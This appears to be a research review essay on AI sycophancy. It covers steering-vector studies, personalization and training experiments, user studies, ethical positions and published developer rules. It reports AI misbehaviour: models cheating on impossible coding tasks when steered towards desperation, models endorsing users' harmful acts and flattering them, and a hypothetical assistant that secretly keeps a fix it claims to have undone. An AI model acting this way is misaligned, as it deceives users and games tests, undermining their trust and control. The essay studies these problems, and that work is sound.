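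A reply's tone also doesn't always reveal what is influencing the model. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, changing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the model's rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, and in some cases its text showed no sign of desperation.

### Agreement and praise are separate

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. They used questions about simple facts and sums. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. They included only questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so its mistakes weren't due to ignorance.

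The researchers found a vector for each behaviour by comparing the model's activity with and without it. In the early stages of processing, the vectors for deferring to a mistake and agreeing with the truth were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity later fell to about 0.07. The vector for praise was almost unrelated to both throughout. So the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently in later processing, even though "I agree" looks the same in both cases.

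The researchers could also change each behaviour separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards mistaken agreement changed the rate of mistaken agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the rates of the other two behaviours changed by about 1 point at most. The separation was less complete in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of one other behaviour by 7.9.

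These results are consistent with Anthropic's trade-off if the "loving" vector is a mixture. Suppose that *w* is the direction for warmth and *s* is the direction for mistaken agreement, that both have length 1, and that they are at right angles. If the "loving" vector is *v* = 0.8*w* + 0.6*s*, adding it increases both. But a researcher could first subtract the part of *v* that lies along *s*:

*v* − (*v* · *s*)*s* = 0.8*w*

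Here *v* · *s*, which measures how far *v* points in the direction of *s*, is 0.6. Steering with what remains of *v* after removing that part would change only warmth. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for their three behaviours, and each still responded to steering.

Neither study tried it with "loving". Vennemeyer and colleagues also didn't test warmth or emotional validation. Their examples of praise were remarks like "You are fantastic", which is different from comforting someone. Warmth may therefore be harder to separate from agreement than praise is. Still, a developer who reduces one kind of sycophancy should check the others, because a model could stop accepting false claims but keep telling everyone they are brilliant.

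### The assistant's role

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured emotional support and independence of judgment separately. They gave nine models the same questions with and without details about an invented user, such as age, job and personality. Another model then compared the two replies. The table shows how often the reply written with the details scored higher, so 50% means the details made no difference.

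| Task | More emotional validation | More hedging | More accepting of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging the user's conduct | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | not reported | not reported | 70% |

For advice and conduct, the last column measures whether the model accepted the user's framing of the problem. For the debates, it measures how open the model was to the user's opinion after the user simply agreed or disagreed with the model.

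Kelley and Riedl's explanation is that an adviser uses personal information to diagnose the problem, while a debating partner uses it to stay on good terms. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The debate result is the clearest failure, because the user's age and job don't affect whether biofuel is sustainable. In one model, replacing the description of the user with neutral text removed the effect, so the longer prompt alone didn't cause it.

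The advice result looks better, but challenging the user isn't always good judgment. If the description says the user is anxious, a model might blame their anxiety for a problem at work when their manager is unfair. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the personality traits often had nothing to do with the question.

The models blamed users about as often with the description as without it. But Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles from real chats made several models more agreeable about similar conflicts. The results may differ because Kelley and Riedl rewrote each conflict in neutral language and asked directly whether the user was justified, which makes it harder for a model to avoid giving a verdict.

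Kelley and Riedl count hedging as part of emotional support, but hedging can also hide a judgment. They acknowledge that real users may take a validating, heavily hedged reply as agreement, even if a careful reading shows otherwise.

In a longer test, one model defended a position for ten rounds against another model playing the user. The user's description alone made no significant difference. But the model gave up its position more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience, and it also became more likely to support what the user wanted now over their long-term goal. Personal experience can be evidence, but spending four years on a book isn't evidence of whether its plot works.

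### Judging before knowing

Models judge strangers more critically than they judge users, so one remedy is to hide which side of a dispute is the user's. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with disputes between a user and someone else. A copy of the model first judged each dispute with random letters in place of "My side" and "Their side". The original model received the copy's verdict before answering the user.

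A Qwen model accepted its copy's verdict in 85% of cases and a GPT model in 79%. Both were still somewhat sycophantic, but much less so than with any of the simpler interventions in the study. The remaining sycophancy is a concern because the models sometimes favoured the user even when they had an unbiased verdict. They also rarely consulted a copy on their own, and often gave it too little information when they did, so a developer would have to build the consultation into the system.

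The experiment hid only the user's identity, but a similar process could work for emotions. In the novelist's case, the model would first receive only the manuscript and the question of whether it is ready for literary agents, and would return a verdict with reasons. In a second call, it would receive her full message and the verdict, and would set the tone, the order of the points and how much to cover tonight. A final check would confirm that the reply still conveys the verdict.

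The first call should cover only questions whose answers don't depend on her feelings, such as whether the plot works, but not whether she should submit the book this month. The process is also harder to use for a quarrel than for a manuscript, because removing every sign of emotion from an account of a quarrel may remove part of what happened.

### Training tone without changing the verdict

Li and colleagues recommend that developers separate empathic tone from judgment during training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on warm rewrites that were meant to change only the tone, but the models still made more factual mistakes.

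Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth wasn't the main cause of such declines. They trained three small models on 15,870 old ChatGPT conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Both versions lowered the models' test scores. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either one. DeepSeek's maths score fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

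So extra training can harm a model whatever tone it teaches. This probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Ibrahim and colleagues' models trained on cold rewrites mostly stayed accurate. Shi and colleagues used many more conversations, which may have done more general damage.

They then tried matching the tone to the task, with 4,803 examples. The replies were direct for maths, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on warm replies to all the same questions. One test measured honesty by checking whether a model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure:

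| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Matching the tone was better than constant warmth for all three models, but two of them were still less honest than before training. The effect on sycophancy was small. The largest gain was Llama's on a forced-choice test, where it avoided the sycophantic answer 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

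Matching tone to the topic also doesn't teach a model what to do when a sad person asks a factual question. A better training set might include the same manuscript from a cheerful writer, an angry one and a sad one, with replies that give the same verdict in different words. It should also include warm replies that disagree and plain replies that agree. If every honest reply in the data is blunt and every warm one is flattering, the model can't learn that a reply can be both warm and honest.

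### Asking for candour

Writing a prompt takes much less work than training a model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the assistant to be "direct and respectful, not combative" and to skip unnecessary praise. Another tells it to begin with agreement and treat a user's objection as a strong reason to change its position. The first prompt is sensible because it requires respect as well as directness, and makes the goal better thinking rather than winning.

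Prompts seem to improve a model's tone more easily than its judgment. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts, including one that limited warmth to emotional subjects and one that warned against sycophancy. With the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini still gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 77% of the time. The test was a forced choice, and both models are small and old, so newer assistants may follow such instructions better.

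The prompts did have some effect on factual accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to always be warm lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%, while the prompt that limited warmth to emotional subjects produced its best score. A user who wants accurate answers can therefore reasonably ask for plain ones, but this may not also produce honest criticism.

### A test that changes only the emotion

The most direct way to find out whether a remedy works is to change the user's emotion and nothing else. A reader could run a small version of this test as follows:

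1. Collect about 50 pieces of writing, some good and some bad, and ask people who know the subject for a verdict on each.
2. For each piece, write a message with a direct question, such as "Is this ready to send to agents?" Make one copy that adds a neutral fact ("I moved house last month") and another that adds an emotion ("I've been very sad this month"). Make a third that presents the piece as a stranger's.
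3. Send every copy in a new conversation with memory switched off. Repeat each one a few times and take the most common verdict, because a model can answer the same message differently.
4. Shuffle the replies and give them to someone who doesn't know which copy each came from. Have them record the verdict as "ready", "not ready" or "none", and rate the warmth separately.
5. Compare the sad copy with the neutral one for each piece, and count how many verdicts became softer and how many became harsher.

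Suppose that sadness softens 12 of 50 verdicts and hardens 3. The net change is 9 verdicts, or 18 percentage points. If sadness had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. If only 5 verdicts changed, 4 softer and 1 harsher, a split at least that uneven would happen about 38% of the time, so it would be very weak evidence of an effect. These percentages come from an exact version of McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used. If the warmth ratings rise and the verdicts stay the same, the model has changed its tone without changing its judgment.

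A researcher can instead isolate stance by keeping the tone fixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants whose instructions were identical on tone and differed only in how to treat the user's views. Identical instructions don't guarantee an identical tone, so the warmth ratings are also useful here for checking whether it stayed the same.

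Shi and colleagues ran a paired test, EmoFact, in which they added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each of 1,664 questions, making 13,312 versions. They tested two small models, each in its original form and after each of the two kinds of training. Emotional remarks made all six models slightly less sycophantic, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. However, the sycophancy questions had fixed choices, so the models couldn't give evasive replies.

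### What the paired test misses

A model that flatters everyone equally would show no change between the sad and neutral copies, so the test also uses the stranger's copy and the experts' verdicts to detect that flattery.

A single message also can't show how the model responds when its answer disappoints the user. The tester could add a second message in which the user says "I was really hoping you'd say it was ready" and gives no new reason, then count any reversal as sycophantic. In such conversations, Pulipaka and colleagues also mark a reply down if someone who read only the opening would come away with the user's preferred conclusion, even if the reply corrects it later.

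The test uses emotions that the user states, but an assistant often has to infer them. Rewriting a message to sound sad without saying so is more realistic, but it changes many words at once, so it's harder to tell what caused any difference in the response. The tester should also record advice about timing, such as waiting a month before submitting, separately from the verdict on the book.

Finally, a remedy can go too far. A prompt that Shi and colleagues wrote to limit warmth made one model less supportive in conversations about mental health, apparently because the model applied an instruction against unnecessary warmth too literally. In EmoFact, Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% when the user sounded emotional, and it sometimes gave crisis resources instead of answering. Suppressing every kind of agreement would also stop a model from agreeing with users who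 are right.

This is why the test needs ready manuscripts as well as unready ones. A developer who tested only unready ones could think a candour prompt had worked when the assistant was still wrong just as often. Suppose half the manuscripts are ready, and the prompt raises the share of unready ones that the assistant correctly criticises from 60% to 90%, but also raises the share of ready ones that it wrongly rejects from 5% to 35%. The assistant then misjudges 22.5% of the manuscripts both with and without the prompt.

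## Is a pleased user a well-served user?

One defence of appeasement is that users like it. Adults know more about their own lives than a chatbot does, and if they prefer kindness to accuracy, it isn't obvious that a company should overrule them. Many people do prefer agreement. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 Americans described a personal situation and talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that agreed.

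People who chose this assistant were more likely than the others to say that their assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is good evidence of what felt good to them, but it doesn't show whether the assistant served them well. Several experiments provide evidence on that question.

### Agreement in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 models with people. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

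According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, since it is about the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). If so, people endorsed 39% of the actions in the requests for advice and the models endorsed about 87%. For the advice and the harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly took a side, which were under a third of a typical model's replies.

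*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from the biologist Shaoshuai Meng. Meng objected that Reddit voters and other strangers are a poor substitute for the people we normally ask for advice, since friends flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen judges with no stake in the quarrel, and that paid online raters gave similar results. They agreed that nobody knows how the models would compare with close friends. Both points seem fair, but a model that is no worse than a flattering friend could still give bad advice.

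The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an approving or disapproving model, over eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval:

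| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, probably because people already had opinions about those. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval.

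A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either rating. This fits the distinction between tone and stance, because people were swayed by the verdict rather than the friendliness of the wording. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Some described the model as "objective" or "fair". One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. In one example, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed (Stanford, 2026). The model called this "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship beyond money.

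Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in these experiments: they compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a later experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

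There is strong evidence that an assistant's verdict changes what people think of their own conduct, and that they prefer verdicts that favour them. There is much weaker evidence that agreement does more harm than a noncommittal reply.

### Three weeks of agreement

Harm might also build up slowly. The same researchers had 1,364 Americans use a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one or none. Those with an assistant talked to it 12 times over three weeks about personal matters where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic assistant felt better after the conversations than people with the neutral one, and said they were more likely to act on the advice.

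However, their general well-being was no better, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. The statistics are consistent with this, but the difference is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade.

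### People who say agreement helped them

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. By a rough count based on word lists, about 10% of the discussion was positive about flattery or similar behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern. Some people said that validation had helped them recognise abuse, stop criticising themselves or get through an autistic meltdown, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

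Others in the same forum described harm. A user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT made the anxiety worse by giving illness statistics on request. Another had been sure a project would succeed, but gave it up after learning that the praise for it was flattery. Afterwards, that user found no encouragement believable.

Interviews with people in romantic relationships with chatbots show how hard it is to judge users' reports that a chatbot has helped them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one participant said that a companion had helped a lot with anxious feelings, but didn't know if its answer was right or "just the answer I wanted to hear". Another took medication more regularly because their companion encouraged it. These benefits may well be real, but people who felt worse may have stopped using their chatbots, which would make them less likely to be interviewed.

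Experiments offer better evidence that support can help. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), replies from general-purpose language models made people feel more able to cope with verbal harassment. The replies acknowledged people's feelings and suggested what to do. People who have just been harassed usually have good reason to be upset, so a model can validate the feeling without endorsing anything false.

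Comfort can also come from changing a person's mind. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people rethink painful beliefs about a breakup. They randomly assigned 254 adults to either one session with the chatbot or a survey alone. A week later, distress had fallen more in the chatbot group, by about 0.7 standard deviations among those who finished the study, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Because the control group had no conversation, the trial can't show that rethinking works better than simple agreement.

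### Satisfied patients

Medical researchers have debated this question for longer than AI researchers have. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had rated their doctors. The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission the next year than the least satisfied quarter, and cost 8.8% more to treat. In the subset whose deaths were tracked, the most satisfied quarter were also 26% more likely to die over an average of 3.9 years. The study adjusted for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

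One possible explanation for the link between patients' satisfaction and their risk of death is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments they don't need, some of which do harm. Another is that very ill patients get more of their doctor's time, are grateful for it, and then die of their illness. Fenton and colleagues considered this second explanation and found the link became stronger when they left out the sickest patients. Their measures of sickness were fairly crude, though, and could have missed a good deal of illness.

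*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, by other researchers, reanalysed the data and separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from those it couldn't have. The health researcher Ron Hays gives the figures in *Responding to Arguments Against Use of PROs* (2015). The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of a death that care couldn't have prevented, which suggests that underlying illness explains at least part of the link. Their risk of a potentially preventable death was 23% higher, which wasn't statistically significant. But only 21% of the deaths were potentially preventable, so the result doesn't rule out a real effect.

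Over half of the patients were also in a different satisfaction quarter a year later. Those who stayed in the top quarter had a risk of death only 9% higher than those who stayed in the bottom quarter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the five questions about care, only the one about whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient was significantly linked to mortality. This link again looks like a result of sick people getting more attention.

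Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided much of this problem by measuring care and satisfaction in different patients of the same doctors. They calculated how much unnecessary care, such as scans for ordinary back pain, was given to patients of 100,743 doctors and other primary care professionals, then compared this with ratings from a separate sample of their patients. Professionals whose patients got the most unnecessary care did not have happier patients, and their patients were less happy about waiting times. As with antibiotics for children, doctors who agree to unnecessary care to please people may not make them any more satisfied.

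Fenton's study is therefore poor evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death. It also says little about the effects of giving patients what they ask for, because the survey asked whether doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. A doctor can do all of that while refusing a request. Most research links satisfaction with better care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review in which 77% of 55 studies found a positive association. Users' ratings of an assistant might likewise be a good guide to how well it helps in general, but a poor one when the right answer is unwelcome.

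### Two cases

What an assistant should do in those cases is partly an ethical question, and two examples help to compare the main positions on it.

A man's father has died of a heart attack. That evening the father had complained of indigestion, and the son had told him to take an antacid and go to bed. The son asks an assistant, "Was it my fault?" An earlier call for an ambulance might have saved his father, but the son had no particular reason to suspect a heart attack.

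A developer asks an assistant to fix billing software that marks invoices as late one day too early. The assistant fixes it correctly. An old automated test now fails because it contains the same mistake. The developer writes, "You broke the tests. Undo this garbage."

### Doing what the user wants now

If an assistant should do what the user wants in the moment, it should tell the son that nothing he did made any difference, and it should apologise to the developer and undo the fix.

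This is half right about the developer. It is her code, so she can have the fix undone for any reason. But if the assistant also agrees that the fix was wrong, she will go on charging customers late fees they don't owe, which she presumably doesn't want. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, discusses a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought that stopping him would not really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The assistant needn't go that far. It can tell the developer that the test contains the original mistake, offer to correct the test, and undo the fix if she still wants that.

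Someone who favors deferring to users can accept all this and say that an assistant should defer to what users would want if they knew the facts. That position is much better, but it no longer supports appeasement, because users need honest answers to form such wishes.

The son's case is harder because he may want comfort whether or not it is true, as some people knowingly do. His question doesn't show that he does, though, and people who ask whether something was their fault usually want an answer they can believe.

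A user's later approval doesn't settle whether the assistant served them well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs Claude had endorsed expressed no regret, apparently because they still held the beliefs.

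### Looking after the user's welfare

A second position is that the assistant should prioritize how the user's life goes in the long run. On this view, it should explain the fix to the developer, since wrong invoices will cause her more trouble than a moment's irritation.

Concern for the son's welfare doesn't automatically favour honesty. If a lie would end his guilt and he would never find out, he might be better off with the lie. But an assistant can't know this. The son may read the medical report, or mention the indigestion to a doctor whose reaction reveals the truth. He may also half know already, in which case flat reassurance won't work for long. And if assistants generally tell grieving people that nothing could have been done, hearing it will comfort nobody, including the many people for whom it is true.

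A better answer separates whether he could have saved his father from whether he is to blame, since "fault" can mean either. The assistant can say that he made a reasonable guess from what he knew that evening, that people often mistake heart attacks for indigestion, and that he sees the warning signs clearly now only because he knows how it ended. If he asks directly whether an ambulance could have saved his father, the assistant can say that it might have, but that this doesn't mean he is to blame. His guilt may ease because he has a truer view of what he did, and the assistant wouldn't have to change its answer if he saw the medical report.

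Some cases have no such solution. If the son had been driving drunk, he would be at fault, and an assistant shouldn't deny it. It could still let him talk, and it doesn't have to press the point on a night when he can hardly cope.

One objection is that it is paternalistic to withhold comfort for a user's own good, for example by deciding that a bereaved man must face facts. This is a fair criticism of an assistant that volunteers painful details he didn't ask for, or refuses to listen until he agrees to see a therapist. It is a much weaker criticism of one that declines to say something false, because he can still ask someone else, stop the conversation or decide what to believe. False comfort can be called paternalistic too, since the assistant would be deciding, without asking him, that he can't handle the truth. That decision would often be wrong, because people tend to overestimate how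 badly honesty will go.

The developer's case shows a danger in the welfare position. An assistant that is sure it knows best might pretend to undo the fix while leaving it in place. The invoices would be right, but the developer would have lost control of her own software.

### Respecting the user's autonomy

Manipulation is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, argues that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits someone's weaknesses to steer their decisions. It bypasses people's judgment without their noticing, whereas persuasion gives them reasons they can examine, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative but is obvious to them.

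This suggests testing whether the assistant's influence would still work if the user knew about it. If the son learned that the assistant had said "nothing could have been done" only because it predicted that he would be upset, the words would no longer comfort him. He would probably not mind learning that it had chosen gentle words and begun with what he did right. The developer would object to "You're right, my mistake" if she knew that the assistant had said it just to calm her down, but not to "I've undone it, though I think the test is what's wrong."

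The test allows for tact, though a critic could object that all tact is partly hidden. It requires only that an approach would still work if the person noticed it. A kind doctor doesn't announce that she is speaking slowly because her patient looks frightened, but speaking slowly would still work if the patient noticed.

A general warning isn't enough to show users how a reply is influencing them. The participants who knew a reply came from an AI were still swayed by it, and a label like "this assistant may be agreeable" wouldn't help the son identify which sentence to doubt.

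Sharma and colleagues add that respect for autonomy also limits honesty about values. In their framework, an assistant disempowers people if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Whether a late ambulance call could have mattered is a question of fact. How much a son owes his father is partly for the son to decide, and an assistant that delivers a confident moral verdict on it could be taking over a judgment he should make himself. (They don't object to deference as such, since people can reasonably choose to rely on someone else.)

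A weakness of this position is that it gives little guidance on how kind to be. An assistant could pass the test by giving the son an accurate and open but cold account of survival rates, so the kindness has to come from concern for his welfare.

### Not inferring emotion at all

The most cautious view is that an assistant shouldn't estimate what users feel at all. An assistant that never guesses at a user's mood can't misread or store it, and would be less able to single out the people who are easiest to flatter, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do. Users also may not want software to study their moods when they ask for a bug fix.

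This works well for the developer. She explains in her message what went wrong and what she wants, so the assistant can answer it properly without deciding how angry she is.

Ignoring the user's feelings works badly for the son. Anyone who understands the question "Was it my fault?" after a death will realise that the person asking is probably in pain. An assistant that ignored this might treat the question as a request for statistics. If he added that he should have died instead, the assistant would need to consider that he may be in danger, even though he hasn't said so. Ignoring his mood also wouldn't stop an assistant from being agreeable if training had made it so.

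A narrower rule is easier to defend. The assistant could use what a message conveys to understand that message, but would need the user's consent to analyse faces or voices for emotion or to keep a record of moods. This keeps most of the benefit in the son's case. It gives up some accuracy, but current systems infer emotion from tone of voice and faces so poorly that the loss would often be small.

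### When the user asks for gentleness, or for bluntness

An explicit request removes much of the guesswork and should normally settle the tone. If the son writes "please be gentle", the assistant should be gentle without probing whether he needs it. He can also decide what he hears. If he says he doesn't want to know what an ambulance could have done, the assistant can leave it out, because choosing not to hear something is different from being deceived about it.

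When a user who wasn't to blame says "Just tell me it wasn't my fault," the assistant can honestly say most of what he wants to hear. If he had been to blame, it could offer sympathy without saying whose fault it was. Users can also ask for a pep talk before an interview or a letter in the voice of a forgiving father. The assistant can write these wholeheartedly because both sides understand that they aren't its own assessment.

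Such a request carries less weight when granting it would harm other people. The developer can ask the assistant to be cheerful, but not to write a report assuring her customers that incorrect late fees are correct.

When a user says "be brutal," an assistant should stop softening its criticism, but it should not find more faults than there are. An assistant that invents objections to satisfy someone who enjoys harsh criticism is still telling that person what they want to hear. One of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied had asked for both honesty and kindness, instructing the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently. That request is sensible, and it separates tone from stance.

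Developers could let users choose how much an assistant flatters them. Researchers at MIT are testing whether assistants should adjust their flattery to the user, perhaps with more encouragement for a nervous new employee and less for an experienced manager, but they have no results yet. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers distinguish "verbal" sycophancy, such as reassurance and praise, from "numerical" sycophancy, in which the model shifts a factual answer towards what the user believes. A setting for reassurance seems reasonable, but it is hard to see who would knowingly choose to get wrong answers.

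Requests can also go out of date. Suppose the developer set her assistant to "always be blunt" months ago, when she was tired of compliments on her code. Tonight she writes that her father has died and asks whether she should have called an ambulance. She chose the setting for code reviews, so the assistant shouldn't assume she meant it for this.

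## What do developers' rules and the law allow?

When a user hasn't said how gentle or blunt to be, or said so only months ago about something else, an assistant relies on how its developer trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. Both sets of rules let an assistant consider the user's feelings but tell it not to flatter. Laws vary more from place to place. The EU restricts software that infers emotions from faces and voices, while China, New York and California require some chatbots to look for signs of distress.

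### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its rulebook, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The novelist's hard year is such context. But according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Under these rules, the assistant may use her mood to work out what she needs from a review, but not to decide whether the book is ready.

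*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond after hearing relevant information or thinking for longer. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already had second thoughts.

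Suppose the novelist asks the assistant to email her manuscript to thirty agents. If it suggests waiting, she will probably be annoyed now, but after thirty rejections she might wish she had waited. OpenAI allows the model to tell her she might regret sending the emails, but not to secretly send only five of them.

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sorts instructions into levels of authority. Contextual cues or a user's history can override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, a user who asks for realistic pirate talk has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. Only explicit instructions can override higher-level defaults, and some rules can never be overridden. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. An inferred mood is only a contextual cue, so it could override a guideline but not, by itself, a higher-level rule.

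OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to respond differently when a user is distressed. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that was meant to help the model recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The company added a test for emotional reliance too.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and GPT-6-Astra was still often sycophantic in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues.

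### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more space to reasons and character than to separate rules. Storyboard18 quotes its aim of supporting "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. It accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

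The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's. It rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to avoid being deliberately vague. That would rule out telling the novelist that only she can know when her book is ready.

Feelings can still affect what Claude emphasises. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Claude could give much the same answer to the son who told his father to take an antacid.

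Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference matters less here than it might seem, because both companies ask what a user would want on reflection. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI removed material on kindness and a section on loving humanity while describing the change as retiring style guidance. The objection is fair, because kindness includes caring what happens to the novelist after she reads the reply, as well as wording the reply kindly. OpenAI's new value of care covers some of this.

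Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A customer service agent would therefore not be allowed to invent an exception to the refund policy to calm a furious customer. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

### Counting swear words in Claude Code

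On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), by the independent developer Alex Kim, the company had shipped a file containing the full, readable code with the program. Developers found a short list of patterns for detecting frustration among the roughly 512,000 lines. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code flagged profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appeared to log that the user had expressed negativity.

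Kim told Scientific American that the detector didn't change Claude's replies, and called it a "product health metric" that shows whether users are getting more or less frustrated from one release to the next. Some blogs said it did change the replies, but Kim's account deserves more weight because Kim had analysed the code. However, the leaked code was for the program on the user's computer, so it can't show everything Anthropic does with the logs. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

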